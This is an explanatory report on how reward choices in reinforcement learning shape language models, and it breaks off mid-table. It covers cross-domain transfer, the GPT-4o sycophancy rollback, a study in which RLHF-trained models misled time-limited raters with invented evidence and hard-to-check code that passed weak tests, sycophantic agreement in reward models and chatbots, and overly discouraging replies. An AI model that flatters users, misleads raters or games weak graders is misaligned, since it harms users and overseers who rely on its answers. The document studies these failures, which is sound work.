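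All these scores come from a language model's preferences, and a judge may favor the same kinds of answers as the reward model. Yin and colleagues therefore had Gemini 3.8 Flash judge three of the runs again. It scored all of them lower, and the gap shrank from 31.3 points to 13.0 on AlpacaEval (21.9% against 8.9%) and from 15.2 points to 7.7 on Arena-Hard. The order stayed the same, and both gaps were far larger than the margin of error of about 2 points. The chat run wrote longer answers, but it still led on Arena-Hard by 77.0% to 62.8% after an adjustment for length and formatting. Agreement between two AI judges is still weaker evidence than a comparison by people, and it doesn't show whether the preferred answers were more accurate.

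Qwen3-8B-Base, a model twice the size, showed almost the same pattern. Training on mathematics with a verifier led to 82.4% on MATH500 and 35.6% on AlpacaEval, and training on chat with the reward model led to 81.0% and 63.6%.

### Training on both

A developer who wants both kinds of gain can mix the prompts or train on each kind in turn. Yin and colleagues tried both, using 5,000 prompts in total for each mixed run and 5,000 per stage for each two-stage run.

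| Training | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, reward model for everything | 78.6 | 12.9 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Mixed, verifier for mathematics and reward model for chat | 81.0 | 14.1 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Mathematics with verifier, then chat with reward model | 83.2 | 14.7 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Chat with reward model, then mathematics with verifier | 80.4 | 13.2 | 52.2 | 80.2 |

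Mixing the prompts preserved nearly all of the mathematics gain and most of the conversational gain, even though each domain had half as many prompts. Using the verifier for the mathematics half improved mathematics slightly but lowered the AlpacaEval score by 7.5 points. That drop may come from how the rewards were scaled rather than from the verifier. In this run the team divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring them closer to the verifier's scale. The spread of rewards affects how strongly each half influences the policy, so a different divisor might have produced a different balance.

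The order of the two stages mattered less than it would appear from AlpacaEval alone. Adding a mathematics stage after chat lowered the AlpacaEval score from 61.2% to 52.2%, but the Arena-Hard score barely changed. When web questions followed chat instead, the AlpacaEval score was 60.4%.

### Skills the base model already had

One explanation for the mathematics results is that Qwen3-4B-Base could already solve many of the problems and needed only a little training to do so reliably. If so, almost any sensible reward might be enough.

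The speed of the improvement fits this explanation. After a single pass through the 5,000 chat prompts, the MATH500 score had risen from 71.6% to 77.2%, about three-quarters of the eventual gain. A full run on 1,000 chat prompts reached 76.4%. The AlpacaEval score, in contrast, kept rising with more chat prompts, from 34.8% with 1,000 to 46.4% with 3,000 and 61.2% with 5,000. The larger runs also had more training steps, so the extra prompts may not account for the whole increase.

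Repeated attempts give more direct evidence. Yin and colleagues sampled each AIME problem 32 times and calculated the chance that at least one of k attempts would be correct:

| Model | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.7 | 17.2 | 33.3 |
| Mathematics with verifier | 14.3 | 23.8 | 38.9 |
| Chat with reward model | 11.7 | 21.8 | 36.7 |

With four attempts, the untrained model solved more problems than either trained model solved with one. Training mostly increased the likelihood of correct answers that the model could already produce. At 32 attempts each, the trained models kept a small lead overall, but the untrained model outperformed both on the 2026 exam.

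*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which even random or incorrect rewards improved performance in mathematics. Those gains were often large in Qwen models and much smaller in other families. Yin and colleagues' results with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct also fit this pattern. The model's MATH500 score began at 43.6% and ended between 42.6% and 47.8%, whichever prompts and reward they used. The reward again made little difference, but the model also improved little overall.

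Better formatting accounts for almost none of the mathematics gain. On MATH500, the share of problems with a reasoning error fell from 26.6% to about 20%, while correct reasoning with a badly formatted answer was rare throughout. Formatting matters more in code. In many MBPP programs, the untrained 8-billion-parameter model spelled out the characters for a line break instead of using actual line breaks. When the team repaired these programs, the model's score rose from 9.8% to 43.1%, so part of any gain in code may come from learning to format programs correctly.

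The experiment is therefore good evidence that the type of reward matters little when training brings out a skill the model already has. It is much weaker evidence about skills the model must learn over a long training run. In a long run, a verifier's small advantage on the hardest problems could grow, and the policy has more time to exploit a reward model. DeepSeek limited its use of preference-based rewards in R1's training to reduce such exploitation.

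### What the experiment did not test

Every task in the experiment had a single prompt and a response of limited length. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on longer tasks. The model, Kimi K2.7 Code from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, trained on 1,700 tasks built by experts. Some required a change to a real software project and others required a finished product in a command-line environment, and hidden tests scored the results. The model improved on all six outside benchmarks, by 4.7 to 20.0 points. On one benchmark of software builds that take hours, it went from completing 1 task in 20 to 5 in 20. These gains show that training with good tests can carry over to longer coding tasks and unfamiliar agent software. But there was no matching run with a reward model, so they don't show that the tests were necessary.

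Yin and colleagues gave their models no safety training and did not test them on advice. A judge's preference for a chat answer is weak evidence of whether a plan for stopping sertraline is safe. But the experiment weakens the argument that advice must lag because its answers have no automatic check. Conversation had no such check and improved more than anything else in the table, at least by the judges' standard.

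### Transfer depends on the starting model

Several other studies found that training in one domain helped other domains little or even harmed them. Nearly all of these studies used verifiers alone, so they do not contradict the finding about reward type, but they raise doubts about how far gains spread. Differences between the starting models explain part of the disagreement.

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, compared 18 open models with the versions they were trained from. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.9 points in the domains each model was trained on and fell by 3.2 points in other domains. Individual results outside the training domains ranged from −28 to +24, and the models differed in many ways, so the team also ran its own experiment. Training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 40,000 mathematics problems raised its accuracy in mathematics by 3.1 points and lowered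 it in the other domains by 1.8 points.

That model had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, so it had probably made most of the easy, general gains still available to Qwen3-4B-Base. When Hu and colleagues started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, mathematics improved by 6.5 points and the other domains by 1.4. They emphasise that the gap between the practised domain and the rest was about 5 points in both cases. But whether the other domains improved or got worse depended on the starting model. The policies that Lai and colleagues trained on chat prompts fit the same pattern. They started from Qwen3-8B, a finished reasoning model, and got worse at competition mathematics.

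Hu and colleagues' most relevant result for advice comes from tests of knowledge in areas such as medicine, law and finance. Across existing models trained on mathematics, code or both, accuracy rose by 11.1 points in mathematics and 5.8 in code but fell by 0.3 on the knowledge tests. Checkable answers in the target domain did not guarantee progress either. A model that the team itself trained on 40,000 knowledge questions became worse on the knowledge tests and better at mathematics.

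### Some skills need their own data

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on 3,000 problems from each of six domains. In *simulation*, the model predicts a program's output, or works out its input, without running it. In *tables*, it answers questions about tabular data. An automatic check scored each answer 1 or 0. The table shows the gain in accuracy over the untrained model, in points.

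| Trained on | Mathematics | Code | Science | Logic | Simulation | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 17.0 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Code | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| Science | 16.5 | 1.3 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Logic | 5.8 | 6.8 | 5.2 | 25.4 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| Simulation | 13.4 | 5.8 | 7.7 | 4.4 | 8.0 | 8.7 |
| Tables | 11.5 | 4.6 | 6.2 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 23.2 |
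| All six | 19.5 | 9.7 | 8.2 | 23.7 | 7.5 | 21.7 |

Training on any domain improved the model's mathematics scores. Science questions raised them by 16.5 points, almost as much as mathematics problems did. Logic, simulation and tables gained much less from training on other domains and needed their own data. Cheng and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining data included a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so training on any domain brings out those skills, while skills in logic, simulation and tables have to be learned. They did not measure the pretraining data directly. A 32-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern.

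All six domains had checkable rewards, yet the gain from a domain's own data ranged from 3.7 points in science to 25.4 in logic. A model's abilities can therefore become uneven even when every domain has a verifier. The model trained on all 18,000 problems (last row) matches or nearly matches the best single-domain result in every column, so these domains interfered with one another very little.

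Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest match to the Yin experiment in *When Domains Interact*. They also started from Qwen3-4B-Base and went through 5,000 problems 15 times, though with GRPO and verifiers only. Training on mathematics, science, logic or puzzle problems each raised MATH500 scores by 18 to 26 points. Logic problems raised accuracy from 21% to 98% on a logic test about people who always lie or always tell the truth, but no other kind of problem raised it above 33%. MATH500 and HumanEval may be among the easiest tests to improve by training on other domains. If Yin and colleagues had included this logic test, they might have reported much narrower transfer.

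### Imitation and practice

A model can also learn mathematics by copying solutions, but this tends to harm its other abilities more than reinforcement learning does. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open reasoning models and found that most had not transferred their gains in mathematics to other tasks. Models trained by imitation did worst. To isolate the cause, they trained one version of Qwen3-14B-Base by reinforcement learning, with correct answers as the reward, and another to imitate a larger model's long solutions to the same mathematics problems.

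The average mathematics score rose from 27.7% to 53.8% with reinforcement learning and to 49.8% with imitation. On four tests that need little reasoning, including one on following instructions, the average rose from 45.7% to 53.2% with reinforcement learning and fell to 21.1% with imitation. The version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026 also identifies on-policy training, where the model learns from its own responses, as the cause of the better transfer, whether the learning signal comes from rewards or supervised examples.

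Yin and colleagues saw the same contrast. All their reinforcement learning was on-policy, and it raised the MATH500 score. Imitating 5,000 mathematics solutions lowered the score from 71.6% to 65.8%, and imitating 5,000 conversations lowered it to 46.2%.

The size of the positive transfer is less certain. Huan and colleagues measure it with a transferability index, which divides the average relative gain on other tasks by the average relative gain in mathematics. With reinforcement learning, the index was 29% for tasks that need little reasoning. Nearly nine-tenths of that came from CoQA, a test of answering questions within a conversation, where accuracy rose from 10.0% to 28.2%. CoQA contributed so much because the index uses relative gains, which are larger when the starting score is very low. Accuracy on following instructions rose only from 69.2% to 70.0%.

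### Format can look like transfer

A model that knows an answer but writes it in the wrong format usually scores zero. Training in one domain can teach the model the format that a test in another domain requires, or make the model forget it. Either effect will look like a change in ability on a benchmark.

The base model Qwen3-4B-Base scored 71.6% on MATH500 in tests by Yin and colleagues, but only about 40% at the start of the runs by Yang and colleagues. Much of the 18 to 26 point gain that Yang and colleagues report may therefore come from the model learning to answer in their setting. On GPQA, a science test with four options per question, their model started at about 10%, below the 25% that guessing would give. Adding mathematics training after science training lowered its science score from 38.3% to 25.4%, while the reverse order gave 40.8%. The model may have lost scientific ability,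 or it may have stopped choosing options in the expected way.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) report in *Can One Domain Help Others?* that training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems lowered its average on two code tests from 67.5% to 60.6%. Its HumanEval score rose from 70.1% to 82.0%, while its MBPP score fell from 64.8% to 39.2%. Both tests consist of short Python tasks, so a general loss of programming skill is an unlikely explanation. The researchers gave the model three worked examples for each MBPP problem and none for HumanEval, which may explain part of the difference. Training on code lowered the base model's MATH500 score from 56.4% to 50.8% but raised that of an instruction-tuned version from 69.0% to 72.0%. Li and colleagues attribute the loss to rigid habits from the code data that left some answers in a form the grader couldn't read.

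The length of training matters for the same reason. In the Yin experiment, one pass of mathematics training with a verifier cut the HumanEval score from 58.5% to 7.3%, but after five passes the score was 81.1%. Stopping after the first pass would have suggested that mathematics training destroys the ability to program. Longer training isn't always safer, though. When Cheng and colleagues trained on harder mathematics problems, the HumanEval score dropped suddenly at around step 100 and ended 9.2 points lower than with a broader selection.

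### Costs that accuracy scores miss

In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that RLVR can make models overconfident and less careful about instructions even while benchmark scores rise. On one set of factual questions, DeepSeek-V3 left 480 unanswered, while DeepSeek-R1, which had much more reinforcement learning, left 81. On the questions both attempted, R1 was right 34.6% of the time and V3 27.5%, and R1's stated confidence was closer to its actual accuracy. Tu and colleagues describe R1's answers to the questions V3 had declined as only modestly accurate.

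The results for smaller models suggest that reinforcement learning is not always responsible. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct left 1,136 questions unanswered, while a version that had imitated R1's solutions left 102 and a version trained with reinforcement learning left 103. Imitation alone made the model answer almost everything, and its confidence also became less reliable. None of the nine tests in the Yin experiment was designed to measure whether a model admits it does not know, so the experiment could have missed a similar change.

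## When approval is the reward: GPT-4o's flattery and answers that mislead raters

In the Yin experiment, a higher conversational score meant only that a judge liked more of the model's answers. People can like a wrong answer, so a model trained on approval may learn to please them without learning to answer correctly. Researchers call this sycophancy, and *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes two forms. In sycophantic agreement, the model repeats a user's false claim even though it answers a neutral version of the question correctly. In sycophantic praise, it flatters the user, whether the user is right or wrong.

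### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The company finished the release on Friday, and by Sunday it had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. According to the longer of OpenAI's two public accounts, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

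OpenAI trains its chat models by reinforcement learning with several reward signals. In choosing them, it considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its published guide to model behaviour (the Model Spec), and whether users like them. The signals' relative weights shape the finished model. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. They were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, and one of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies.

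Before launch, the combined model also generally did well in offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, but none of the tests that OpenAI required for launch measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they did not explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive results from users.

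The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem. It measured thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of replies and patterns of use, and the new reward signal also came from thumbs ratings. If people approve of flattery, a model that learns to flatter will look better in both training and testing.

### What OpenAI established and what it suspected

OpenAI said that it had added the thumbs signal, that it had no launch test for sycophancy and that some testers had expressed doubts, but it was less certain about the cause. Its "early assessment" was that the combined changes may have tipped the model towards sycophancy. It believed they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had likely amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

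OpenAI did not identify the primary signal or report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, so it is unclear from its account how much the ratings contributed. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from earlier that week, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. It also describes thumbs ratings as a regular part of how OpenAI teaches its models, whereas the later account describes them as an additional signal in this update. OpenAI may have previously used the ratings in some other way, but neither account explains the difference.

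A hypothetical example shows why the suspected mechanism is plausible. Suppose that correcting a user who is wrong earns 0.5 points more total reward than agreeing, and that three changes to training each shift the balance 0.2 points towards agreement. Any one change leaves correction 0.3 points ahead, so testing each one separately would reveal little wrong. All three together put agreement 0.1 points ahead, and training starts to make the model more agreeable. This can happen even if the primary signal is as accurate as before.

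Most of the remedies in the second account concern the review before launch. OpenAI said it would let problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It was adding sycophancy tests, planned to let volunteers try certain models early, and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing. In the first account, OpenAI also promised to change the feedback itself by giving much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

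### Raters with three or ten minutes

OpenAI did not publish figures for how often the withdrawn model was wrong. An earlier experiment with much smaller models measured both approval and correctness. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on two tasks. (This is a different team from the one that wrote *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*.)

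In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Raters had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, and raters had ten minutes to decide whether it worked and could run it on their own test cases. The reading task had 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and the programming task had 10 students with experience in Python. For each task, raters judged answers to 250 questions without knowing which version of the model had written them.

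The next table shows how the raters' judgements changed after training. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

| Task and reward used in training | Change in approval, points | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
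| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three experiments, so the rise in approval did not reflect better answers. In the first row, the raters' error rate ended up higher than if they had tossed a coin.

Carelessness by the raters does not explain the results. Wen and colleagues paid more for correct judgements, and raters on the reading task used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained. Raters on the programming task spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

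The trained models' wrong answers were harder to spot. In the reading task, the original and trained models both invented evidence, but the trained model's inventions were more convincing and its arguments more consistent. In the programming task, the trained model wrote tangled code that was hard for raters to follow, so they had to rely on the few tests they wrote themselves. One of its programs passed every test that a rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem failed the rater's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set. Similar incentives could teach AI agents to exaggerate the quality of their work.

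### Why programming suffered too

The reward in this experiment was weak, even though programming is supposed to be the domain with reliable rewards. During training, a program scored 1 if it passed the two simplest of the problem's tests, which numbered 34 on average. People judged the programs only after training. Wen and colleagues chose this rule to imitate human raters, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The rule's scores correlated at 0.59 with human judgements, almost as high as the 0.63 between two people's judgements.

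The team also trained a model with the full set of tests as the reward. Correctness improved, and raters accepted its wrong programs much less often than those of the model trained on two tests. The reading task showed the same contrast when the reward depended only on choosing the right answer. The subject was the same in each comparison, so the difference came from the grading. Training with either a hurried rater or a verifier that has only two easy tests can produce a model that writes programs that merely look correct.

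The reading results are more disputed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that major bugs may explain much of the effect. The training code cut the stories so short that, by their estimate, about 88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the story at all, so it could not recognise the right answer even when the policy had enough text to find it. The main way to score well was therefore to sound convincing.

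Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model, but gave both models the full story. They also used the newer Llama 3.1 8B as the policy and asked it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose to about 70%, and they found no sign that the policy was learning to mislead. They did not repeat the human study or the programming task, where the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

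Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. Both teams agree that this reward model could not check the answers, but they disagree about whether ordinary RLHF has the same limitation. The experiment is therefore good evidence of what a policy learns when its grader lacks the relevant facts, but weak evidence of how often this happens in practice.

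### Support for a risky decision

People who rate advice often lack the relevant facts. Suppose a user writes, "On Monday I'm leaving my job and putting my savings into a friend's café. I've made up my mind. Please back me up." The user attaches the café's accounts, which show two years of heavy losses. One reply congratulates the user and offers to draft a resignation letter. Another is friendly but points out that the losses would use up the savings in eight months and suggests keeping the job for now.

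The rater sees only the reply, not the accounts. The first reply is warm and does what the user asked, while the second is discouraging and relies on figures the rater cannot check. If the accounts had shown a healthy profit, the supportive reply might have been the better one, but the rater, judging by tone, would have given it the same score.

Suppose that raters prefer the supportive reply 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model fitted to their choices will score it 0.41 points higher. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that, under the tilt described earlier, training makes agreement more common exactly when agreeing replies have a higher average value of e^(λr) than correcting ones. In this example, all agreeing replies share one score and all correcting replies share a lower one, so each unit of λ multiplies the odds of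 agreement by 1.5.

The table assumes that the policy initially supports the plan in 30% of its replies. A correcting reply scores 0 and has a true quality of 1, and a supportive reply scores 0.41 and has a true quality of −1.

| Strength of tilt, λ | Supportive replies | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 39% | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 76% | 0.31 | −0.53 |
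| 20 | 99.9% | 0.41 | −1.00 |

The last row shows β = 0.05, the drift penalty in most of the RewardBench 2 training runs. Real training usually stops well short of this theoretical limit, but a preference that only three in five raters share can eventually make almost every reply supportive, while the average score rises throughout.

The change also depends on the starting policy. For a weak tilt, it is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the initial share of agreeing replies. A policy that supports the plan 30% of the time initially shifts about 21 times as fast as one that supports it 1% of the time. Sycophancy should therefore grow most slowly on questions that the model already answers the same way whatever the user believes.

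A few very unpopular agreeing replies can also make training reduce agreement, even if raters prefer it overall. Fitting a reward model converts each preference rate to log-odds, so extreme preferences count heavily. Suppose raters choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine-tenths of comparisons, but in the rest it is so reckless that they choose it only 2% of the time. They still choose agreement 54% of the time overall, but its average log-odds are slightly below zero, so a weak tilt toward higher reward will slightly reduce agreement.

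Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs, and they prove that it departs less from ordinary RLHF than any other correction that does this. In the café example, the developer would subtract 0.41 points from every supportive reply, which would keep the share of such replies at 30%. The correction does not remove sycophancy from before training. It also requires a way to tell when the user is wrong, because the same penalty would discourage support for a sound plan. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with the correction.

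### What user ratings can tell a developer

User ratings also contain information that is hard to get elsewhere. Users know whether the program they asked for ran or the explanation they asked for helped. OpenAI defended thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on similar grounds, noting that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Other evidence suggests that people's preference for agreement is fairly weak. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined human comparisons from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, the last of which has annotators from five countries. HH-RLHF's raters were crowdworkers, who chose the more helpful reply as if they had written the request themselves. An AI grader scored each reply from 0 to 6 for how far it agreed with the user's claim.

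| Dataset | Preferred reply agreed more | Equally | Less | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 |

Much of the preference for agreement was also reasonable. For correct factual claims, where agreement is the right response, the gap was more than 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their data weaken the simple theory that models flatter because people generally prefer agreement.

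But a weak preference can have a large effect after training. Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable reply 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, close to the 60% in the café example. The comparison is imperfect, since the more agreeable reply may also have been better in other ways. A reward model could in principle learn to favour agreement only where the user is right, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that it might learn to associate agreement with reward in general. They did not train models to test this.

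Who does the rating also matters. For false claims about moral or personal matters, the gap in favour of agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred replies that agreed less. Shapira and colleagues suggest that people who rate answers to their own questions may share the misconception in the question, so a reply that repeats it looks correct to them. Chatbot Arena and ChatGPT's thumbs ratings both work this way. However, the three datasets differ in many other respects, so this comparison does not test the idea directly.

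User ratings are therefore most useful for things the user can observe when rating, and the user can't yet observe whether the café will fail. A developer could ask the user to rate the answer again a year later, or have experts write criteria for a good answer in advance.

### Sycophancy in reward models and AI graders

Reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake in a minority of cases. Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, for example by having the user suggest a wrong answer while admitting doubt. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

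They then tested whether these scores predicted behaviour. As N increased, best-of-N selection chose sycophantic replies more often on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and less often on the others. The same reward model can therefore make a policy more sycophantic on some questions and less on others, and an average over all questions would hide the difference.

Replacing human raters with an AI grader may not solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a version of Claude Opus to write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The request did not mention sycophancy, but the supportiveness rubric penalised replies that "challenge the user's position". The social harmony rubric called for avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong.

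The team trained Llama 3.2 3B with rubrics for 20 such values, and separately with rubrics that favoured the opposite of each value. The final models agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases with the first kind of rubric and 36.9% with the second. The gap was small, but it grew steadily during training and was in the same direction for all 20 values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had picked these values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. When they tested 20 randomly chosen values, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

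### Newer chatbots

Developers can reduce sycophancy by measuring it and including it in the reward. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a training signal. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports sycophancy scores on a fixed set of test conversations of 0.145 for GPT-4o, 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early tests with real users, sycophantic replies were 69% less common from the fast model than from GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. The scores on the fixed set may overstate the improvement if the test resembled the scoring used in training, but the drop in real conversations is stronger evidence.

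OpenAI kept learning from user preferences. The router that chose which GPT-5 model would answer a request continued to train on how often people preferred each response, along with measured correctness and other signals.

Efforts to reduce sycophancy can also go too far. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more likely to give "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. In the café example, a model with this fault might criticise the plan even if the accounts were healthy.

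Models from different developers still vary widely in how often they agree with users inappropriately. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus, 3,298 messages designed to elicit sycophantic agreement. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 47.9%. It averaged 34.2% when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% when the user seemed open to it.

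Adding a short profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate for every model, by 7 points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. This result supports OpenAI's suspicion in 2025 that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. But the profiles and messages were artificial, so the figures do not measure how often such agreement occurs in ordinary use.

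Sycophancy also varies by subject. In May 2026, Willison quoted Anthropic's findings on how people ask Claude for personal guidance. Sycophantic behaviour was unusually common in conversations about spirituality (38%) and relationships (25%). On both subjects, a grader usually has no reference answer to check against and hears only one side of the story. But users may also press harder for agreement on these subjects, so we can't conclude from these figures alone that poor rewards caused the difference.

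## Health advice graded against doctors' criteria

Unlike most patients, doctors can judge medical advice, but they can't read every reply a model writes during training. In HealthBench, a test OpenAI released in May 2025, doctors wrote a rubric for each question in advance, and a language model grades replies against it. Researchers have since used rubrics as training rewards, so they can use health to test whether a better reward produces better advice.

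### How a reply earns its points

HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations about health, and the model being tested writes the next reply in each. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a similar benchmark in Chinese, 262 doctors wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation, and GPT-4.1 grades the replies against them. The doctors came from 60 countries. About 39% of the criteria concern completeness and 33% accuracy, while the rest cover awareness of context, communication and following instructions.

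Criteria that describe faults have negative points. The score for the conversation is

score = (points of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive points)

The guide to an open-source version of the test, Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, illustrates this with a 45-year-old woman who has type 2 diabetes. Her doctor wants her to start insulin, but she is scared of needles and worried about low blood sugar. The full reply in the table comes from the guide, and the weaker reply is a hypothetical variant that doesn't address her fear of needles and includes a made-up detail about her blood tests.

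| Criterion | Points | Full reply | Weaker reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why doctors prescribe insulin | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gives instructions for safety monitoring | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Addresses the fear of needles | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Recommends consulting a professional about the dose | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Invents clinical information | −8 | 0 | −8 |
| Gives an overly technical explanation | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 22 | 8 |
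| Score | | 22/22 = 1.00 | 8/22 = 0.36 |

A very bad reply can score below zero. The overall result is the average across conversations, with a negative average counted as zero.

To check the grader, OpenAI compared its verdicts with doctors' verdicts on about 60,000 pairs of a reply and a criterion. The measure, macro F1, weights met and unmet criteria equally, so a grader can't score well by always answering "met". The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that the grader agreed with doctors about as much as doctors agreed with each other. That is a good result, but it is an easy standard to meet where doctors often disagree.

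### Turning criteria into a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained models on rubrics. For a prompt x with k criteria, the reward for a reply y is

r(x, y) = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)

Here cⱼ is 1 if the grader judges that the reply meets criterion j and 0 if not, and wⱼ is the weight of that criterion. Dividing by the total weight makes rewards comparable between prompts with long and short lists of criteria. RLVR is the special case with a single criterion, that the answer is correct. Unlike HealthBench, the formula has no negative points, because Gunjal and colleagues reworded each fault so that a reply earns credit for avoiding it.

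Language models wrote most of the rubrics. GPT-4o wrote them for about 20,000 medical questions and o3-mini for about 20,000 science questions, using a reference answer for each. The rubrics average 7.5 criteria. Essential criteria have a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9.

One medical question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because rapid correction can cause complications. The rubric has two essential criteria (applying the formula and recommending about 150 mEq), three important criteria (explaining the partial correction, showing the steps and using the patient's data), one optional criterion and one pitfall (failing to mention the risk of overcorrection).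 The rubric's weights add up to 5.3.

Suppose one reply does the calculation correctly but then recommends all 780 mEq. If the grader credits the formula, the steps and the patient's data, the reward is 2.4/5.3, or 0.45. Another reply says only that the man should get about 150 mEq for now, as a partial correction, because correcting too fast is risky. Its reward is 2.6/5.3, or 0.49. The rewards differ by only about 0.04, although the second reply is safe and the first recommends about five times as much.

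### Rubrics compared with simpler graders

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, sampling 16 replies per prompt, and used GPT-4o-mini as the grader. They compared five kinds of reward:

- a rating from 1 to 10 with no guidance;
- a rating from 1 to 10 against a reference answer;
- four general criteria, such as being concise, applied to every prompt;
- the weighted sum of criteria written for that prompt;
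- a rating from 1 to 10 by a grader that sees all the criteria for that prompt.

The last of these did best overall. Compared with the unguided rating, it produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a difficult multiple-choice science test. The general criteria did worse because they didn't cover what mattered in each question.

In another experiment, the team trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

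| Training | HealthBench score |
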